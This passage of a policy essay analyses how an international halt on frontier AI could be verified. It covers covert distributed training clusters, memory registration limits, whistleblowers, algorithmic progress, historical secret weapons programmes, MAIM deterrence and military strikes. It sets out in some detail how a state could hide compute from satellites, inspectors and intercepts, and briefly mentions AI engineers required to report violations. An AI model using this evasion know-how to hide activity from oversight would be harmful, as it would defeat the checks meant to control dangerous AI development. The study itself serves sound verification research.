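MIRI changed its definition of a cluster in response to the simulation. The draft treaty already banned linking small clusters to train a large model, but if inspectors found one such cluster, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network. The draft also limited computing speed but not memory. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the limit and still hold a large model.

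MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit, which would require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow. According to the announcement, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also estimates five times as many sites, but an extra cost of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

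According to the announcement, such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and some of the technicians visiting them would surely talk. But five times Rahman's 34 sites is only 170, and a state could probably staff that many with people it had vetted.

Rahman rates the memory limit as moderately effective against states, which seems generous, because a state already hiding chips has no reason to stay below a registration limit. It only has to keep each site too small for satellites to recognise. Scher and Thiergart considered a network of 20 sites, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 MW, and thought a state could probably hide all of them. They added that a 30% cost increase would not deter a government. Counting chips is the stronger defence, because distributed training wastes computing power and so needs more chips in total.

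### People who know

A covert project also needs people, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named for well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. Those lists probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres.

Secrecy gets harder as staff grows because each additional person could expose the project. Suppose each person has a 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. A team of 50 would have a 78% chance of keeping the secret for the year, and a team of 500 an 8% chance. The 0.5% figure is illustrative, and a state could lower it by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, which is easier with a small team.

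*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research. Eight concern covert projects, and the first of these is whistleblowing. The paper's model for rewarding whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could encourage defectors.

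Intelligence agencies could watch the people most likely to be recruited. A few hundred researchers would be enough for a frontier team, and many of them have public careers. If dozens left their jobs and stopped publishing within a few months, other governments would have good reason to ask where they had gone. Agencies could also look for unusual hiring and payments, or intercept messages between officials and suppliers.

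Intercepting training traffic is much less promising. The chips in a single data centre communicate over an internal network that outsiders cannot see. A distributed run uses the internet, but Rahman calculates that each site could get by on less bandwidth than an average American household connection provides. Encryption would also hide the content.

Automation may weaken all the detection methods that depend on people. As AI systems take over research and programming, a covert project will need fewer staff, though it will still need leaders and people to maintain the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems used as engineers to report violations. A covert project could remove that behaviour, but this would add to the number of people who could report it.

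### Checking limits on research

Research is harder to detect than large training runs because it can use very few chips. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of MIRI, who examined the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created about half of these techniques with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

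Many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, however, so researchers need bigger clusters to test them, and those are easier to find. If a covert project ran these tests on declared chips, inspectors reviewing the training code might notice unpublished techniques. Scher considers this review one of the most valuable of the 28 methods. Most of the others, such as resident auditors and automated code checks, also apply to known laboratories or declared chips.

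A ban would probably also discourage research that nobody could detect. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. The guess is speculative, and it has little bearing on a project that a government has ordered. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do the research without human experts.

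### Which methods need consent

States can use some of these methods on their own, but several depend on access that only the suspect state can grant:

| Method | Without the state's consent | With its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Fully usable | The state also agrees not to interfere |
| Aircraft | Only by covert overflight | Regular flights over agreed areas |
| Electricity records | Only through espionage | Utility data and meters at suspect sites |
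| Whistleblowers | Rewards and asylum abroad | Regular private meetings with staff |
| Interviews | Only people who have left the country | Researchers and officials still there |
| Interception and spies | Usable, but the state will resist | Little change |
| Inspections | None | Entry at short notice |

The first nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on national technical means. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) takes this as a sign that states are relatively willing to accept monitoring from a distance. They have more reason to resist inspectors. An article in War on the Rocks argues that each additional assurance in an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information.

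Interviews are less useful if staff can lie convincingly. Scher includes polygraphs (lie detectors) among the 28 methods but notes that scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

Challenge inspections could settle many suspicions. Finding one site of a distributed network could provide evidence of the others, but inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue after losing a few sites. Rahman cites US and Russian inspections of each other's nuclear facilities as a precedent, but those took place at declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse, although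 no member has ever used this power.

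## Whether discovery would come early enough to act

The other parties would find a covert project in time if discovering it and responding effectively took less time in total than the project needed to build a dangerous system. Both times are counted from when the cheating state begins to divert chips and prepare sites, which may be years before it trains anything.

### How long a training run takes

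Developers usually get about 40% of a chip's rated speed out of a large training run. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents perform about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and simple division gives the length of a run:

| Size of run | With 10,000 H100-equivalents | With 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 10 months |

Inspectors could not interrupt a seven-hour run, and three days would barely be enough to arrange a visit. To stop a run near the MIRI draft's legal limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties would therefore have to discover the project while the state was still gathering chips and building sites. Missing one such run would matter little, since many existing models were trained with more compute. Larger runs are more worrying, as is the research that many small runs would allow.

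Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a dangerous system. If it took 10²⁷ FLOP, a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to keep a large site, or many smaller ones, hidden for most of a year after finishing its preparations. A project with 10,000 would need eight years, by which time many of its chips would probably have failed.

### Adding up the chances of discovery

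If satellites, informers and financial records each had an independent 30% chance of exposing a project in a given year, the chance that all three would miss it would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. That leaves about a 66% chance of discovery within the year.

Suppose the project needs two years to prepare and ten months to train its model, and the other parties need six months to respond. They would have 28 months to find it and a 92% chance of doing so.

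In practice the methods would not be independent, because one government would be working against all of them. A state that can keep its staff quiet is probably also good at disguising buildings and payments. Suppose half of all cheating states were so secretive that each method had only a 5% chance a year of finding the project, and the other half so careless that each method had a 55% chance. The average annual chance per method would still be 30%, but the chance of finding a project within 28 months would drop to 65%. Against a secretive state, the chance over those 28 months would be only 30%. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why adding methods helps least against the states that are best at hiding.

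### Better algorithms

The eight-year run in the table assumes that training methods stand still. They have been improving quickly, though estimates of the pace differ:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of roughly two to six each year.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates. One of them, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, has the requirement halving every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year.
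- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the factor at about six, or nine among the most efficient models, with a range from 3 to 40 for the latter.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking at the least computing that any model has yet needed to reach each level of ability. The result depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

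At any of these rates, a project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would do better to wait for improved methods than to start training at once. If it had access to every improvement and chose the best starting date, it could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP run in about 2.9 years at a threefold yearly gain, two years at sixfold, and just over one year at sixtyfold.

But a worldwide industry achieved those rates by publishing many of its ideas and testing them on enormous clusters. A halt would outlaw that research. If progress slowed to a tenth of the threefold rate, the project would gain nothing by waiting, and the run would again take about eight years. In addition, the 60-fold estimate measures how fast developers match an ability that someone has already achieved, whereas a project trying to pass the frontier would have nobody to copy.

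Past progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale contributed only a factor of 2.6. A small covert team could not count on steady yearly gains if progress depends on rare breakthroughs, particularly ones that help only in large training runs. But if the team did make such a breakthrough, outsiders would have no trend from which to predict it.

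### Models saved from before the halt

A covert project could also use existing AI systems as researchers. A trained model fits on a few storage drives, and a halt would not erase the copies a state already had. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. Such agents would let a small team run more experiments, though the chips running them would not be available for training.

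The date of a halt therefore matters. Scher and colleagues warn that advances in AI could weaken their proposed agreement. Once saved models could do AI research without human experts, a secret project might need much less time to build a dangerous system, while the other parties would still need months to gather evidence and agree on a response.

### The argument that a covert project would be slow

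The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes *Plan A*, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. *AI 2040* expects the scenario's covert project, which has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, to advance slowly. Roughly half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, so the covert project would have about 0.5% as much computing power for research as everyone else. The plan also calls for declared projects to advance mainly by adding chips, because a covert project could copy their better algorithms but not their chips.

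The argument is stronger for *Plan A* than for a halt, because legal projects keep advancing under *Plan A* and a slow covert project falls behind them. Under a halt, legal projects stop advancing, so even a slow covert project would gain on them. Such a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents could finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about two months, so if it were slow, the cause would have to be a shortage of ideas and of computing power to test them.

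The other parties would also find it hard to judge how far such a project had got. One suggestion is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project with as many chips as they think a secret project might have. Aaron Scher of MIRI is undecided about this. It would give the authorities a better idea of how long they had to act, but they would have to do research that the halt bans.

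### Secret weapons programmes

Sceptics often cite weapons programmes that states hid for years. Five well-known cases give some idea of the delays, although several of the dates are approximate:

| Programme | Start | First outside signs | Exposure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons organisation | About 1973 | Anthrax outbreak near a military plant in Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A senior scientist defected to Britain, 1989 | Private British and American protests, 1990; first visits, 1991; Russian admission, 1992 |
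| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About 1982 | Suspicious purchases, by 1990 | Defectors and inspectors, 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War |
| Natanz, an Iranian enrichment plant | About 2000 | By 2002 | An Iranian opposition group, August 2002 | IAEA visit, 2003; UN sanctions, 2006; Israeli and American strikes, 2025 |
| Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant inside a mountain | About 2006 | By about 2007 | The US, Britain and France, September 2009 | More UN sanctions, 2010; American strike, 2025 |
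| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | About 2001 | Hints from 2005; photographs of the interior, 2007 | The US, April 2008 | Israeli strike, September 2007 |

Other governments took about 16 years to get firm evidence of Biopreparat, nine for Iraq's enrichment program and six for Syria's reactor. A covert AI project that needed three years would have finished before discovery if it had stayed hidden as long as any of these. The two Iranian plants came to light sooner, but this did not lead to a quick solution. Iran began enriching uranium at Natanz in 2006, more than three years after the plant became public, and the UN imposed sanctions only at the end of that year.

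Human sources were essential in most of these cases. Defectors exposed Biopreparat and helped expose Iraq's programme, and an opposition group publicised Natanz. Satellite images alone had not shown what the Syrian building was, and Israel identified it as a reactor from photographs its agents had obtained.

The list is not a fair sample, because it leaves out any programme that was never discovered. But several of the programmes on it faced weak checks. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and before 1991 the IAEA looked almost entirely at sites that states had declared.

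Mauricio Baker, who led the survey of six verification layers, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used verification system for each of three kinds of agreement: bans on acquiring nuclear weapons, limits on American and Russian arsenals, and test bans. Those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and caught all of them. Weaker, earlier systems repeatedly missed undeclared nuclear facilities, but other governments discovered the programmes, or the states running them abandoned them, before they produced a weapon. Iraq came close to producing one, and governments greatly strengthened inspections as a result.

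Baker expects that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than those states managed in the nuclear case. This assessment dates from 2023 and applies to training on thousands of specialised chips, which Baker singled out as relatively easy to verify. States could begin with a limited system and expand it, as they did with nuclear inspections. But if they adopted a halt in an emergency, they might not have time to let a weak system fail and then improve it.

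Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more cautious. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than the results of technical calculations. That year's treaty did not cover underground tests.

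Daley expects the same problem to arise with AI and to reinforce itself. Better AI analysis would help inspectors spot violations, but it would also let them infer more secrets from what they saw. States would restrict access to protect those secrets, and domestic opponents could then use the remaining doubt to demand even more assurance.

The nuclear analogy holds best for supply chains, since both technologies depend on scarce equipment from a few producers. It is weaker for materials, because uranium and plutonium emit radiation that makes them unusually easy to track, while a chip switched off in a warehouse has no such signature. Late discovery could also be more serious with AI. A state with its first bomb still faces rivals with many more, but Daley notes that a large lead in AI might become a lasting monopoly. If the sceptics are right about superintelligence, a single detection failure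 like the one in Iraq could be irreversible.

### How sure governments would have to be

Evidence of a covert project would probably arrive in pieces. Suppose officials think there is a 5% chance that a certain site is breaking the halt, and then receive a report that would be ten times as likely if the site were breaking it as if it were not. The chance rises to 34%, which might justify an inspection but hardly an attack. A second report of equal strength from an independent source would raise it to 84%.

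Mistakes in either direction could do great harm. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. If the United States responded with sabotage, it might start a needless conflict. If its analysts instead overlooked a new kind of model, it might not respond at all.

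Governments have struggled before to decide whether to act on uncertain intelligence. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq based on intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Four years later, its agencies were confident that Syria had a reactor but much less confident that it had a weapons programme, and President George W. Bush declined to bomb the site. Israel had fewer doubts about acting and bombed the reactor about six months after obtaining photographs of it.

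Under MIRI's draft, states would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and use harsher measures only if those failed. Sanctions could push a state to open a suspect site, but they would be a poor way to stop a project months from success. They also hurt the states that impose them, which would be a serious obstacle if China or the United States were cheating. In the more modest US-Chinese agreement that Daley considers, the parties would settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. That would save time after a discovery, although they would still have to agree on the facts.

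### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give its owner sole control of superintelligence. Attacks would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres.

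MAIM depends on good espionage. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that intelligence agencies already have every reason to spy on rival projects and that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax. They add that frontier training needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Those conditions fit the open race of 2025 much better than a covert project under a halt, because such a project would design its sites and security to avoid notice from the start.

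AI Frontiers doubts that spies could judge progress even in an open race. Chips and buildings are the easiest to count, but they do not reveal new algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

Hendrycks proposed fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without people, as the red line at which a rival would attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is close to the last possible moment to react, and that states could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. It also argues that the logic is circular, because states are supposed to win inspection rights by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat.

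MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Developers whose training run is corrupted can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI would therefore set the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily.

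Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that red lines need not be precise to deter, and that even a determined state would have to spend resources protecting its project. They add that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept verification, which could later support firmer agreements.

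Delaney's review of this debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a 25% chance that such threats or attacks will delay AI development by at least six months. The figure is the product of three guesses: 70% that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, 60% that it would then attack American projects effectively enough to cause the delay, and 60% that the United States would back down. Delaney is considering an open race, but the last two steps would also matter in enforcing a halt, because whoever found a covert project would have to be willing to attack it and the cheating state would have to give in.

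### Force as a last resort

Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI in a 2023 article for *TIME*. If a country outside the agreement broke it, he wrote, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI quotes him. In their book, he and Soares propose that before attacking a data centre, governments should explain why it frightens them, ask for it to be shut down, and warn that they will attack if the owner refuses. They argue for force on the premise that superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people of the state that built it, which would make even a serious risk of war the smaller danger.

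Military action has also entered the mainstream policy debate, for different reasons. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS. Stokes wants the United States to prepare options for stopping China from reaching human-level AI first. The options range from cyberattacks, which Stokes thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, to strikes on data centres.

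Escalation is the main objection. Syria could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 2007, but China, Russia and the United States all could. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI could make rivals disagree about who is stronger, so both might enter a war expecting to win. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike could also make them quick to attack in a crisis. Two of the same researchers, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better defences would make deterrence more dangerous, because if projects could resist cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain.

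A strike also has to hit the right target before training ends. If the project uses many sites, attackers must locate enough of them to stop the work. Once the model exists, its owners can copy it to another country, so destroying the original data centre would no longer remove it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends preparing the United States to withstand a rival's advanced AI rather than trying to restrict progress towards it. It proposes a more resilient AI industry and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. These preparations would help if a covert project produced a system its owners could control, but they would offer little protection if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody could survive a superintelligence.
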